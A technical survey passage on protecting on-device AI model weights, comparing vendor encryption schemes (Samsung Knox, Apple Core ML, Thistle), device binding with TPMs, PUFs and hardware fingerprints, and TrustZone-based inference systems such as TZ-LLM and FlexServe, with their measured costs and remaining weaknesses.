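But the Knox service that decrypted the weights ran outside TrustZone, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in the running operating system could probably have read them from the service's memory. Samsung promised protection only against other companies' apps, although the firmware check did block owners who rooted their phones by installing modified firmware. Samsung acknowledged that model data could remain in a GPU's memory for some time after the session ended.

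Sharing the origin key was also risky. Any supported phone could open any developer's package, so the phones must have held the same private key. Extracting that key from one phone's TrustZone would have exposed every model encrypted for it.

Samsung also warned developers that an app on the list could still probe the model through its outputs. The policy did not limit how many queries a permitted app could make, so a dishonest partner, or an attacker who took over such an app, could have used the answers to train a surrogate model.

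Developers who rely on a phone maker also risk losing the service. Samsung withdrew the encryption tools and removed the programming interface from Android 15, so an app whose only copy of a model was a Knox package would have needed a replacement before the user updated the phone. Even before that, developers needed another method for other brands, and Samsung's *Knox SDK frequently asked questions* lists only certain Samsung devices, including the Galaxy S10, S20 and S21.

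### Apple's encrypted Core ML models

Core ML is Apple's framework for running models inside apps. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) explains how a developer requests an encryption key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server generates the key, keeps a copy and links it to the developer's team account. Xcode then encrypts the model when it builds the app or prepares a separate download. The first time the app loads the model, the iPhone fetches the key and stores it securely. The file stays encrypted, and the decrypted model exists only in memory.

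The key belongs to a team rather than to a list of apps, so the binding is looser than Samsung's if a developer publishes several apps. Apple's method also takes the developer much less work. According to *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, the developer adds one setting at build time, and the app loads the encrypted model like any other built-in model.

Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, examined the protection as an attacker would. It uses AES-128, a standard cipher, and FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key and decryption. Pastuszak could not extract the key because the code is so heavily obfuscated.

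He then attached debugging tools to a running app and found where it passes inputs to the model. By calling the same functions with his own inputs, he could use the encrypted model without decrypting the file. Samsung's warning about permitted apps therefore also applies to Apple's system. An attacker doesn't need the developer's cooperation if he can control the developer's app on his own phone. He gets the model's outputs but not its weights, and he still needs the original app to get those outputs.

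In the 2026 forum thread *Core ML RIP?*, an Apple engineer confirms that Apple still supports Core ML but recommends the newer Core AI for generative models. Developers who move a model to Core AI need to check whether its encryption is equivalent to Core ML's.

### Thistle's signature check on Linux

Thistle, which sells security and update software for embedded devices, describes a scheme for Linux machines with an Arm processor. A loader passes the encrypted model to a small program in TrustZone that holds the key and decrypts the weights. A module in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to the memory area where the decrypted weights are stored. It lets a program read this area only if the program file has a valid signature. The area looks like an ordinary file to the inference software.

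Like Samsung's service, the system checks the caller, but here the approved program reads the weights themselves, so a flaw in that program could leak them. The kernel must also be trustworthy because it controls the memory. Thistle's list of necessary precautions includes secure boot, a ban on unsigned kernel modules and a block on debugging other programs. Without these precautions, an attacker with administrator rights can bypass the signature check.

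These requirements suit a camera or robot whose manufacturer controls the software, but are less suited to a computer whose owner expects administrator rights. Thistle labels its code example "hypothetical" and gives no measurements of speed or memory use.

This design encrypts the model with AES in counter mode, which hides the weights but doesn't detect changes to the encrypted file. An attacker who flips a bit in that file flips the same bit in the decrypted model. The device therefore needs a separate integrity check, which Thistle's *Secure model verification* supplies. At start-up, the application verifies the developer's signature on the model and stops if the check fails. Samsung's design used AES-GCM, which detects changes to the encrypted file during decryption.

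### When each scheme needs a connection

| Scheme | Who can use the model | Where the decrypted weights are | When the device needs a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMGuard | Any software that supplies the key | The app's memory | When the app prepares the model, if the token file is on a server; otherwise not after installation |
| Samsung Knox, until Android 15 | Apps on the model's list | The Knox service and the processor running the model | Once per phone, to obtain the origin key |
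| Apple Core ML | Apps from the developer's team | Memory | The first time the app loads each encrypted model |
| Thistle | Programs with a valid signature | Guarded memory that approved programs can read | Not for the checks, if the keys are already on the device |

Thistle's checks can work offline because the device stores the decryption key in TrustZone. To check the model's signature, the device needs only the developer's public key, which Thistle's *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices* tells developers to install in advance. With Samsung's scheme, a phone that had the origin key could open more models encrypted for that key without contacting the server.

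Under Apple's scheme, downloading an app doesn't download the model's key. Someone who installs the app at home and first opens its AI feature in a place without reception can't load the model. An answer in the forum thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* suggests loading the model when the user first opens the app, when a connection is more likely.

Apple's server can also fail. In July 2025, developers in the thread *ML models failed to decrypt and load* reported that released apps could no longer obtain their keys. The problem disappeared by the next day. One team, which reported errors for all its users, suspected an outage at Apple. According to Apple, a phone never has to fetch the same key twice, so users who had already loaded the model should have been unaffected. Either the team overstated the problem or the stored keys did not always work, so a developer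 who promises offline use should test them first.

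## Tying a model to one device with a security chip or a hardware fingerprint

Device binding makes a model work only on one device or one type of device, so a file copied to other hardware is useless. Samsung and Apple instead tied models to authorised apps, which could run on many phones. To bind a model to a device, the developer encrypts or scrambles the weights with a key that only the right hardware can supply. Some schemes store this key in a security chip, while others avoid storing it by recreating it from tiny physical differences between chips.

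### Sealing a few layers with a TPM

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that holds secret keys and uses them without revealing them to the main processor. *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* (Bang and Lee, 2025) uses a TPM to bind an image-recognition model to a single machine. The method encrypts only the layers the task depends on most, usually the final layer, which chooses the answer, and a block near it. The developer removes these layers from the model file and stores each in its own encrypted file.

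When the app loads the model, it decrypts these layers one at a time with the TPM's key. It copies each layer into the model and overwrites the temporary copy with zeros. Inference then runs on the CPU or GPU as usual. Another machine's TPM doesn't have the key, so the encrypted layers stay unreadable if someone copies them there.

The developer can also make the key depend on how the machine started. During start-up, each program hashes the next one before running it and records the hash in the TPM. The TPM allows use of the key only if the recorded hashes match the approved ones. This prevents an owner who has installed a modified operating system from using the key, but it doesn't stop someone who takes control after start-up, because the recorded hashes stay the same.

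Bang and Lee tested the scheme on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, using a program in TrustZone in place of a TPM chip. Preparing the key took 31.6 milliseconds, decrypting a layer took 3.3, and placing it in the model and erasing the temporary copy took 1.8. With two protected layers, the first load took 127 milliseconds, compared with 100 without protection. That presumably excludes key preparation, which alone took longer than the 27-millisecond increase. Later inferences took 100 milliseconds with or without protection.

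Bang and Lee concede that the scheme doesn't hide the decrypted weights from the attacker they assume, who has full control of the operating system and can read the app's memory. They call this exposure brief, but that seems true only of the temporary copy. Later inferences were no slower, so the software probably kept the decrypted layers in RAM for as long as the model was loaded.

Copying weights from RAM can be easy. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) tried it on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. With ordinary administrator rights and without exploiting a software flaw, he found where the weights of three small models were stored and copied every byte.

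Encrypting only a few layers also leaves the rest of the model readable in storage. A thief with some labelled images could keep the readable layers and train replacements for the encrypted ones. Bang and Lee don't report how accurate such a model would be.

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes between copying a locked model, recovering usable weights and continuing to query the device. The TPM scheme makes the copied file useless, but the owner of a rooted device can still take the weights from memory or train a surrogate on the model's answers.

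### Making a repeatable secret from an imperfect chip

Many cheap devices have no security chip. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, gives such a device a secret by measuring variations that the factory can't control. The best-known type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and tiny imbalances make most cells settle at the same value nearly every time. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip.

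Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, surveyed 37 PUF designs that need only software changes on existing hardware. In the designs that use SRAM start-up values, two chips differed on average in 43 to 51 percent of their bits, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Repeated readings of the same chip differed in less than 10 percent of their bits. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, cite typical error rates of 1 to 5 percent, caused by temperature, supply voltage and ageing.

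An encryption key has to be exactly right, so the device must correct these errors. In a simple method, the developer picks a random secret when registering the device and repeats each bit of the secret five times. The registration software compares the repeated bits with a reading from the chip and writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. The device stores the result, called helper data, and discards the secret.

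| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Secret bit 1, repeated five times | 11111 |
| Chip reading at registration | 10110 |
| Helper data (stored) | 01001 |
| Later reading, with one error | 10100 |
| Later reading compared with the helper data | 11101 |

Most of the bits in the last row are 1, so the device recovers the secret bit correctly. It would get the bit wrong only if three or more of the five cells changed. With a 3 percent error rate per cell and independent errors, that happens about once in 3,900 attempts. But a 128-bit key needs every bit to be right, so recovering it would fail in about 3 percent of attempts. At a 5 percent error rate per cell, it would fail in 14 percent, so practical systems use stronger codes or select the most stable cells.

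Helper data can reveal something about the secret. Someone who reads the helper data 01001 knows that the chip gave either 10110 or 01001. If the chip's cells favour 1, 10110 is more likely because it has more ones, so the secret bit is more likely to be 1. Li and Merchant found that few studies measure how much of the key remains unpredictable after error correction.

In *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022) use an error-correcting code in which each stored bit depends on several neighbouring bits of the key. A change in temperature or voltage can cause several errors in a row, so they also interleave the bits to spread these errors across the key, where the code can correct them separately. The developer encrypts the weights with the resulting key, then sends the device the encrypted model and the input that makes the PUF reproduce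 its response. But their PUF is a dedicated circuit that existing phones don't have.

PUFs that need only software have practical problems too. A device can normally read SRAM start-up values only while it is booting. Some designs stop refreshing part of the main memory and record which cells lose their contents, but this takes one to six minutes. Reading main memory faster than its specification allows produces usable errors in 3 to 90 milliseconds, but only if the device lets software change the memory's timing. Li and Merchant consider this the most practical memory-based method for a running device.

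A PUF leaves no key in flash storage for a thief to find when the device is off. It gives much less protection on a rooted phone, because someone who controls the operating system may be able to run the PUF, record its response or change the helper data.

### Fingerprints of one device or a whole product family

Some measurements identify a type of hardware instead of an individual chip. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) considers three fingerprints for graphics cards. The clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles the GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The finite-precision fingerprint is a hash of small rounding errors, which vary with how the hardware and software carry out a calculation. The third is an SRAM PUF, for which the paper relies on other researchers' measurements.

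Their software hashes the fingerprint to get a key, encrypts the weights with it and decrypts them whenever the model loads. They call this hard locking, because the model fails completely on the wrong hardware. In a test with ten image categories, a small model was right 95.4 percent of the time with the correct fingerprint and 10 percent with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing.

| Fingerprint | What it identifies | Possible values | Error rate |
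|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | A group of related GPU models, with particular software | At most 2²⁰, about a million | Below 0.1% |
| Finite precision | One GPU model or a few related ones, with particular software | Depends on the calculations used | About 5% (estimate) |
| SRAM PUF | One individual GPU | More than 2²⁵⁶ | About 5% (estimate) |

In Clifford and colleagues' measurements, finite-precision fingerprints did not identify individual devices, although they say at one point that such fingerprints do. With the same software version, all cards of the same model gave the same value, and three different models, the A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti, also matched one another. Upgrading PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, from version 1.13 to 2.2 along with the GPU software changed the value on every card tested with both setups.

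A million possible clock fingerprints are too few for a secret key. Each guess took 0.3 seconds of processor time on the small test model, so trying them all would take under four days on one processor core. Clifford and colleagues slow guessing by transforming the weights before encryption, so that a wrong key produces numbers that look like real weights. An attacker then has to run the model to check each guess, which raises the time to 1.3 seconds per guess, or 16 days for all of them. Guessing would take longer with a larger model.

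But an attacker who knows the type of GPU can get the fingerprint by running the published program on a card of the same model, or by looking up the value in the paper. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locks provides security by itself, and they exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware. A family fingerprint can therefore discourage casual copying to other kinds of hardware, but it can't keep a model on one customer's machine.

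### Models that run slowly on other hardware

Clifford and colleagues also propose soft locking, which leaves the model usable elsewhere but makes it slow or inaccurate. It exploits the fact that weak hardware often needs a compressed model. The developer fine-tunes the model to work normally at full size and fail when someone prunes it. With the settings used in the tests, the training minimises

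loss of the full model + (5 − loss of the pruned model)²

The first term keeps the full model accurate. The second is smallest when the pruned model has a loss of 5, which is worse than the loss of about 2.3 from guessing randomly among ten categories. A locked model kept its 93 percent accuracy at full size but fell to about 10 percent after losing a quarter of its weights. The original model lost almost no accuracy from the same pruning.

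A similar lock works against some kinds of quantization. One model kept 91 percent accuracy in a 16-bit format but fell to 10 percent when converted to 8-bit integers. An attempt to make a model work in one 8-bit format but not another failed. It reduced accuracy in the permitted format to 47 percent and made the forbidden one only 6 points worse.

A thief can avoid the accuracy loss by emulating the missing hardware feature in software. On an RTX A6000 card, this roughly doubled the prefill time for a model with 2.7 billion weights, from 436 to 830 milliseconds for sparse calculations and from 584 to 1,098 for 8-bit ones. The thief can also retrain the model. When the lock targeted a model with half its weights removed, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. In some cases, just adding random noise to the weights recovered much of it.

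Soft locking suits a company that runs a model on its own large machines and wants to keep stolen copies off smaller ones. It is less useful to a developer who ships a model to phones, because the phones need the compressed version too.

### One key from two secrets

A developer may want a model to work only on a particular device and only for a customer who has paid. *RBNN* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) combines a user key with a key from the device's physical unclonable function (PUF). Its model has 1-bit weights and can perform up to seven tasks with the same weights. A task key determines the order in which the network uses the weights, so a wrong key puts them in the wrong places. Accuracy on each task was usually within 1 percentage point of that of a model trained for that task alone.

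The task key is the same on every device, but each device needs a different user key. The device combines the user key with its PUF key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Keys of four bits show how this works:

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| PUF key | 0110 | 1100 |
| User key from the developer | 1101 | 0111 |
| Resulting task key | 1011 | 1011 |

If the owner of device A gives his user key to the owner of device B, device B calculates 0001 and scrambles the model. The developer can sell access to one task at a time by issuing a separate user key for each task, and doesn't need to train a new model for each device. But the developer has to register each device first to learn its PUF key.

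The shared task key is a weakness because an owner who reads it from memory can publish it, and other owners can then change their software to use it without a user key. Qiu and colleagues have not built a complete device. They cite earlier work in which a small microcontroller derived a 128-bit PUF key in under a millisecond (44,082 clock cycles at 64 MHz).

Combining a device key with an app's secret in the same calculation would add little protection, because anyone can read a secret included in the app's installation package. Naskar instead proposes checking the app's signature, as Samsung's scheme did. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then encrypts that key and a hash of the app's signing certificate together under the device's public key. Only the device's secure processor can decrypt them, and it releases the key only if the calling app has the right signature.

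In Naskar's design, the key goes to a decryption circuit between the shared RAM and the NPU, so decrypted weights exist only inside the chip. He estimates that the circuit would preserve 98.4 percent of the maximum memory bandwidth, but nobody has built it. The design can't detect altered weights. *LLA* (2025) also puts a secret key inside the accelerator, where it controls how the chip rearranges intermediate values. Both designs would require new chips, so they can't protect models on phones already in use.

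Even then, the owner can train a surrogate on the model's answers. Lyu and colleagues try to trace such leaks by having the device add a faint pattern, based on its PUF, to the model's output scores. A surrogate trained on those scores inherits the pattern, so the developer can recover it and look up which registered device it came from. The pattern survived ordinary fine-tuning, but longer retraining weakened it.

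### AttestLLM: a device that accepts only approved models

Device binding usually stops a model from running on other devices. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead stops a device from running other models, to protect the device maker from resellers who replace the installed language model with an unapproved or unsafe one.

Before shipping the device, the maker slightly changes the weights in each layer to add a watermark. For certain secret inputs, multiplying the layer's output by a secret matrix reveals a signature. The inputs and the matrix are held in encrypted form in a trusted execution environment (TEE), here a protected virtual machine with 512 MB of memory. The model runs outside the TEE.

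After every 100 generated tokens, the TEE randomly picks two to six layers, depending on the model, and gets a copy of them. It runs each layer on the secret inputs and compares the result with the expected signature. If a single bit is wrong, it blocks the model. The TEE has stored the input that each layer needs, so it can check a layer without running the ones before it.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 15 billion weights on an Arm board with 16 GB of memory. On average, the checks increased the time per token by 9.3 percent for 4-bit models and 8.3 percent for 8-bit models. Energy use rose by 7.3 and 7.0 percent. Running the whole model inside the TEE, one piece at a time, increased the time per token by 473 and 626 percent. The watermark barely affected the quality of the answers.

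Random checks can miss a small change. If an attacker replaces 4 of a model's 36 layers and the TEE checks 4 at a time, the chance of missing all the altered layers is 61 percent in one check and 0.7 percent over ten checks (1,000 tokens). If the attacker changes just one layer, the same formula gives a 31 percent chance of missing it in all ten checks.

The system must also make sure the model it checks is the one running. A hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, monitors the model's memory for changes, but it relies on information from the operating system, which Zhang and colleagues assume is trustworthy. The scheme therefore offers little assurance against a reseller who has taken over the running operating system. It also doesn't hide the weights, so the owner of a rooted device can still copy them.

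Zhang and colleagues treat adding a LoRA adapter as an attack, so a phone with AttestLLM would also block an honest owner from adding a personal adapter trained on their own data, unless the maker made an exception.

### Repair, resale, ageing and backup

Replacing a device's main board usually replaces its processor and security chip too, so the repaired device can't decrypt any backup the owner has of the encrypted model. With Bang and Lee's scheme, the developer has to encrypt the protected layers again for the new TPM. With RBNN or Naskar's design, the developer only has to send a new user key or key package, which is small enough to deliver over a poor connection.

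*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format for encrypted model files whose keys can come from a remote server that applies the developer's licence rules. Such a server could issue replacement keys automatically, but it can't verify whether an offline device has broken or the customer wants a second copy. A clinic without a reliable connection would do better to register a spare laptop in advance.

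Ordinary updates can also lock out an honest user. A new version of the operating system changes the hashes recorded at start-up, so the developer has to approve the new hashes before the user installs it. A family fingerprint stays the same when the user replaces a graphics card with another of the same model, but a software update can change it. Clifford and colleagues suggest tolerating small variations, though this also makes a fingerprint easier to guess.

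A key stored in a TPM doesn't change as the device ages, but a PUF's error rate can rise. In the example with five repetitions, a rise from 3 to 5 percent would make key recovery fail more than four times as often. The device could create new helper data while it can still recover the key, but that update would need protection from attackers. Li and Merchant call for systematic tests of software PUFs on ageing devices.

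Device binding ties a model to the hardware rather than its owner, so someone who buys a used device may get a working model with it. The seller loses access and may have to pay again for the next device. If the seller clears the TPM to remove personal secrets, this also erases the model's key, and the buyer needs a new one from the developer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes device-bound licences that prevent the weights from moving between devices.

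*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the company Taalas builds a single model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. The chips generate about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. If someone sells the chip, the model goes with it, and replacing the model means replacing the chip.

Backups matter most for data that only the user has, such as an adapter that took hours to train on a phone. If the app encrypts the adapter with a key tied to the device, the adapter is lost when the phone breaks. The app can avoid this by also saving a backup encrypted with a key that the user controls. The replacement phone will still need a licensed copy of the same base model, because the adapter doesn't work without it.

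## TZ-LLM: running a whole language model inside Arm TrustZone

Device binding leaves the decrypted weights in ordinary memory while the model runs, so the owner of a rooted phone can copy them. A TEE can prevent this if the whole computation happens inside it. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs language models with up to 8 billion weights inside TrustZone, the TEE technology built into Arm processors.

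### How TrustZone divides a chip

TrustZone lets each processor core switch between two states, so it doesn't need a separate processor. Arm's *TrustZone for Cortex-A* calls these states the secure and non-secure worlds. The secure world is the TEE, which has its own small operating system and runs trusted apps, such as one that checks fingerprints. Android and ordinary apps run in the non-secure world. When an ordinary app needs a trusted app, Android executes a special instruction, and a small program called the secure monitor switches the core to the secure world.

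A filter between the processor and the RAM checks each memory access. Documentation from the chipmaker Microchip describes a version with a default region and up to eight more that software can define. Firmware code published by Google defines each region by a bottom and a top address. Everything between them has the same protection, so a region must be one unbroken stretch of memory. Comparing an address with a few boundaries is simple and fast, but the filter can't protect thousands of scattered pieces.

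TrustZone also assigns each device on the chip, such as the NPU, to one of the worlds. Software controls a device by writing commands to addresses called control registers, and a second filter blocks normal-world software from accessing those of secure devices. Many devices can read and write RAM without involving the processor, so the memory filter checks their requests too. Otherwise, malware could use a device to copy secrets out of secure memory.

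This arrangement suits fingerprints, payment keys and copy-protected films, which need little protected memory. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for OP-TEE, a widely used open-source TEE system, gives an example setup with 32 MB. The largest model that Wang and colleagues tested, the 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B, needs about 8.4 GB with its KV cache and working space, more than 250 times as much.

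### Three minutes to the first token

If a phone set aside 8 GB for the TEE each time it started, the model would always be ready, but other programs would lose that memory even when nobody was using the model. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of RAM already used 8.83 GB just after starting, with no apps open. Setting aside 8 GB would leave only 8 GB for everything else, less than the phone was already using.

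The alternative is to take the memory when a request arrives and return it afterwards. When the request arrives, other programs' data is already spread across the RAM in pages, usually 4 KB each, with free pages scattered among them. Linux can keep a stretch of memory available for such requests and let programs use it in the meantime, provided their data can be moved. When the TEE needs the stretch, Linux copies each occupied page elsewhere and updates the table that records where the program's data is. An 8 GB model covers about two million pages.

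Wang and colleagues first built a simple version of this design and gave it a 512-token prompt. This version loaded the model before starting to compute and used only the CPU because the NPU belonged to the normal world.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the inference program, read the model's description and prepare the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | 2.31 s |
| Get memory for the KV cache and intermediate results | 0.17 s |
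| Get memory for the weights | 4.18 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from flash | 4.05 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 s |
| **Total before any computation (cold start)** | **11.60 s** |
| Prefill on the CPU | 164.56 s |

The user would wait almost three minutes for the first token. Most of that is prefill, which the board's NPU could do 12.5 times as fast, in about 13 seconds. The cold start would then account for nearly half of the remaining wait, so a usable system has to speed up both prefill and the cold start.

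Smaller models have a shorter cold start. At the rates in the table, allocating memory for the 1.93 GB 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B file would take about 1 second, reading it about 1 second, and decrypting it about 0.2 seconds.

### Loading each layer just before it is needed

A language model uses its layers in the same order every time, so TZ-LLM can prepare later layers while the NPU computes earlier ones. Wang and colleagues call this pipelined restoration. To prepare a layer, the CPU allocates memory for it, the storage hardware reads the encrypted weights, and the CPU then decrypts them.

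The timeline below shows three layers, assuming each preparation step takes one time unit and the NPU takes two to compute a layer.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Get memory 1 | Get memory 2 | Decrypt 1 | Decrypt 2 | Get memory 3 | | Decrypt 3 | | |
| Flash storage | | Read 1 | Read 2 | | | Read 3 | | | |
| NPU | | | | Compute 1 | Compute 1 | Compute 2 | Compute 2 | Compute 3 | Compute 3 |

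Doing everything in sequence would take 15 time units, and overlapping the work takes 9. At time 4, the CPU could decrypt layer 2 or get memory for layer 3. It decrypts layer 2 because the NPU will need that layer sooner.

The real schedule is more complicated because the CPU also does part of the model's computation, including attention. This computation has priority over preparing later layers, but a long memory request could still delay it. TZ-LLM therefore divides memory requests and decryption into small pieces, so the CPU can switch to the model's computation between them. Overlapping the steps reduced the time to first token by up to 31.7 percent, and dividing the work into pieces reduced it by up to another 16.2 percent.

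The NPU is still idle for the first three units. TZ-LLM can avoid this delay by leaving the first layers decrypted in secure memory after an answer, if other programs don't need the space. In the example, keeping layer 1 cuts the total to 7 units, and keeping layers 1 and 2 cuts it to 6. Keeping layer 3 as well would save nothing, because the phone can prepare it while the NPU works on the others. In the measurements, the wait also gets steadily shorter as the cache grows, up to a point that depends on the model and the prompt length.

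When other programs need memory, TZ-LLM frees the model's last layers first. This keeps the most useful layers and suits the hardware, since the protected region stays in one piece and shrinks only from the top. The TEE erases those weights before it returns the memory.

The normal operating system reads the model file, although the design treats that system as hostile. It writes the encrypted weights directly into newly assigned memory that is still unprotected. The TEE then extends the protected region to cover that memory, decrypts the weights and verifies a checksum. This avoids a second copy of the data, and an attacker who reads the memory before it is protected gets only encrypted weights. The TEE also checks that each new piece of memory directly follows the previous one, in case the operating system supplies a false address.

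TZ-LLM stores a snapshot of the prepared program in flash and restores it for each request to avoid most of the 2.3-second program start-up.

TZ-LLM is less suitable for mixture-of-experts models because it loads all the experts in a layer, even though each token uses only a few. It also keeps all the weights in RAM during decoding, so it can't run a model larger than the available memory.

### Splitting the NPU driver

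Other apps need the NPU for tasks such as improving photos, so the TEE can't keep it permanently. Giving each world its own driver, the software that controls a device, would let them pass the NPU back and forth, but it would add about 60,000 lines of code to the trusted computing base. That is the size of the Linux driver for the board's NPU together with the parts of Linux it relies on. Each handover would also take 32 milliseconds, because the driver taking over has to set up the device again.

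Wang and colleagues noticed that running a single NPU job requires very little of this code. The driver places the job's instructions and data in memory, starts the NPU and waits for the signal that the job is done. They put these functions into a TEE driver of about 1,000 lines. The normal-world driver continues to manage power, clock frequency and the queue of jobs.

When the language model needs the NPU, the TEE puts an empty placeholder job in the normal queue. Once the placeholder's turn comes, the normal driver hands over the NPU, and the TEE driver takes these steps:

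1. It blocks the normal world's access to the NPU's control registers.
2. It waits for any job already running on the NPU to finish.
3. It allows the NPU to access the model's secure memory.
4. It checks that the job is genuine and next in order, then runs it.
5. It returns the NPU to the normal world.

The order of the first three steps matters. If the NPU could reach secure memory before the earlier job finished, malware could use that job to copy the weights.

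Within the TEE, the small driver can control only the NPU, and the NPU can reach only the memory used for its secure jobs. A flaw in the driver therefore shouldn't expose fingerprints or payment keys.

The 1,000-line figure covers only the driver, however. The TEE also runs the inference program llama.cpp and a cryptography library, and the protection of the weights depends on both. Because llama.cpp has to process prompts from the normal world, an attacker who found a flaw in how it handles them might be able to extract the weights. The TEE's operating system would still keep other trusted apps' secrets separate.

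### Results on an Orange Pi

The team tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of RAM and an NPU rated at 6 trillion operations per second. They used 8-bit versions of four models, from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, to Llama-3-8B. They also ran another program that occupied 6 to 13 GB of memory, so that Linux had to move a lot of data. The prompts came from collections of chats, conversations to summarize and tasks that involve operating phone apps.

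| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| The simple TrustZone design | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model that also loads from flash for each request | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer for summaries and app tasks; overhead of 2.5–3.7× for chats | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The large improvement in the first row comes mainly from the NPU, which by itself shortened the wait by up to 87.2 percent. Decoding improved much less because it depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

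The last row is the most relevant to someone who sends an assistant short messages all day. Chat prompts were the shortest in the test, so there was little computation to overlap with loading. Keeping the first layers in memory shortens the resulting wait. Protection slowed moderately long prompts the most, relative to an unprotected model that also loads from flash. It added 22.2 to 55.3 percent to the wait at 128 tokens, compared with 10.2 to 15.2 percent at 512 tokens.

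Results could be better or worse on a good phone. The Xiaomi 15's NPU reached about 16 trillion operations per second in the tests described earlier, so it would finish prefill sooner and leave less time for preparing the next layers. But *Lever* reports that phone flash runs at about 5 GB/s, compared with 2 GB/s for the board's storage, so the layers could also load faster.

When an image-recognition program shared the NPU with the language model, switching between worlds slowed the program by at most 3.8 percent more than ordinary sharing did. Moving memory pages had a larger effect. During prefill, scores on Geekbench, a set of common computing tasks, were up to 6.7 percent lower than with an unprotected model already in memory.

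### FlexServe: protecting memory page by page

FlexServe, from the same institute in Shanghai, doesn't need to find an unbroken stretch of memory. It runs the inference program in TrustZone but protects most of the data with a hypervisor, which controls a second table of memory addresses. Normally, an operating system decides which physical page a program's address refers to. With a hypervisor, the address the operating system chooses passes through the second table before it reaches the RAM. If the hypervisor removes a page from that table, the operating system can no longer access it. The hypervisor can remove any page, so the protected pages don't have to be next to each other.

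Wu and colleagues tested FlexServe on a board with the same type of chip as the Orange Pi, while another program used 8 GB of the board's 16 GB of RAM. FlexServe took 0.57 seconds to get 8 GB of protected memory, compared with 6.44 seconds for a single contiguous block. It can also enlarge the KV cache a few pages at a time and, when memory runs short, encrypt old parts of the cache and move them to flash.

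FlexServe uses the existing NPU driver instead of a new, smaller one. The hypervisor puts the driver in a sandbox with its own table of addresses, so the operating system can't reach the driver or the NPU's control registers during a secure job. The hypervisor also restricts the NPU to protected pages, which prevents a job from writing the weights into ordinary memory. Switching modes takes 0.21 milliseconds.

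Across all the tests, FlexServe produced the first token on average 10.05 times as fast as a simple CPU-only TrustZone design and 2.44 times as fast as an improved version that used the NPU and overlapped loading with computation. When a single model started from flash, the average speedups were 7.15 and 1.85. Compared with an unprotected model that also started from flash, FlexServe took 4.41 percent longer to produce the first token and decoded 3.01 percent more slowly.

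The improved version is Wu and colleagues' own program, which resembles TZ-LLM, but they did not test TZ-LLM itself. Their program obtained memory at only about 1.2 GB/s. On the same type of chip, Wang and colleagues measured 1.9 GB/s under high memory pressure, and 3.8 GB/s with four threads. FlexServe's lead over TZ-LLM may therefore be smaller than 1.85 times. When no other program was occupying memory, FlexServe and the improved version were about equally fast.

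FlexServe has a clearer advantage when an assistant uses several models. A phone-operating assistant might use a model with 8 billion weights and then one with 3 billion. FlexServe can load the second model while the first is still generating text, and take memory from the first layer by layer. In ten tasks of this kind, it responded 2.94 times as fast on average as the improved TrustZone version.

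The two teams disagree about how page-by-page protection affects other programs. Wang and colleagues rejected this approach because the second table slows every program that uses the memory. In their test, Geekbench tasks ran 2.0 percent slower on average and 9.8 percent in the worst case. They prefer the brief disruption from moving pages when the model loads.

Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown of 2.46 percent on another set of tests. To limit it, they switch off the second table whenever the TEE has no protected pages and is not using the NPU. Before the table is switched on again, a component inside TrustZone checks the hypervisor's code and data against a stored hash, which takes about 3 milliseconds. They also found that moving pages can be very disruptive while it lasts. When the TEE took 8 GB as one continuous block of memory, the response time of SQLite, a small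 database program, rose by a factor of up to 3.27, compared with 1.31 under FlexServe.

This solution works best for someone who uses the model occasionally. Keeping layers in protected memory between requests makes the next answer faster, but the second table then has to stay on, which causes a small permanent slowdown. A frequent user has to accept either that slowdown or a full reload for each request.

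### Attacks that remain possible

Both designs encrypt the model file and keep the decrypted weights out of the normal world, which addresses the main weakness of encryption at rest. The owner of a rooted phone can copy the file, search the phone's memory and alter the app, but can't get the weights unless the trusted software has a flaw. The owner can still train a surrogate on the model's answers.

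Neither system tries to stop physical attacks. TrustZone controls access to RAM but does not require its contents to be encrypted. In a cold-boot attack, for instance, the attacker cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. Wang and colleagues expect future hardware with memory encryption to solve this.

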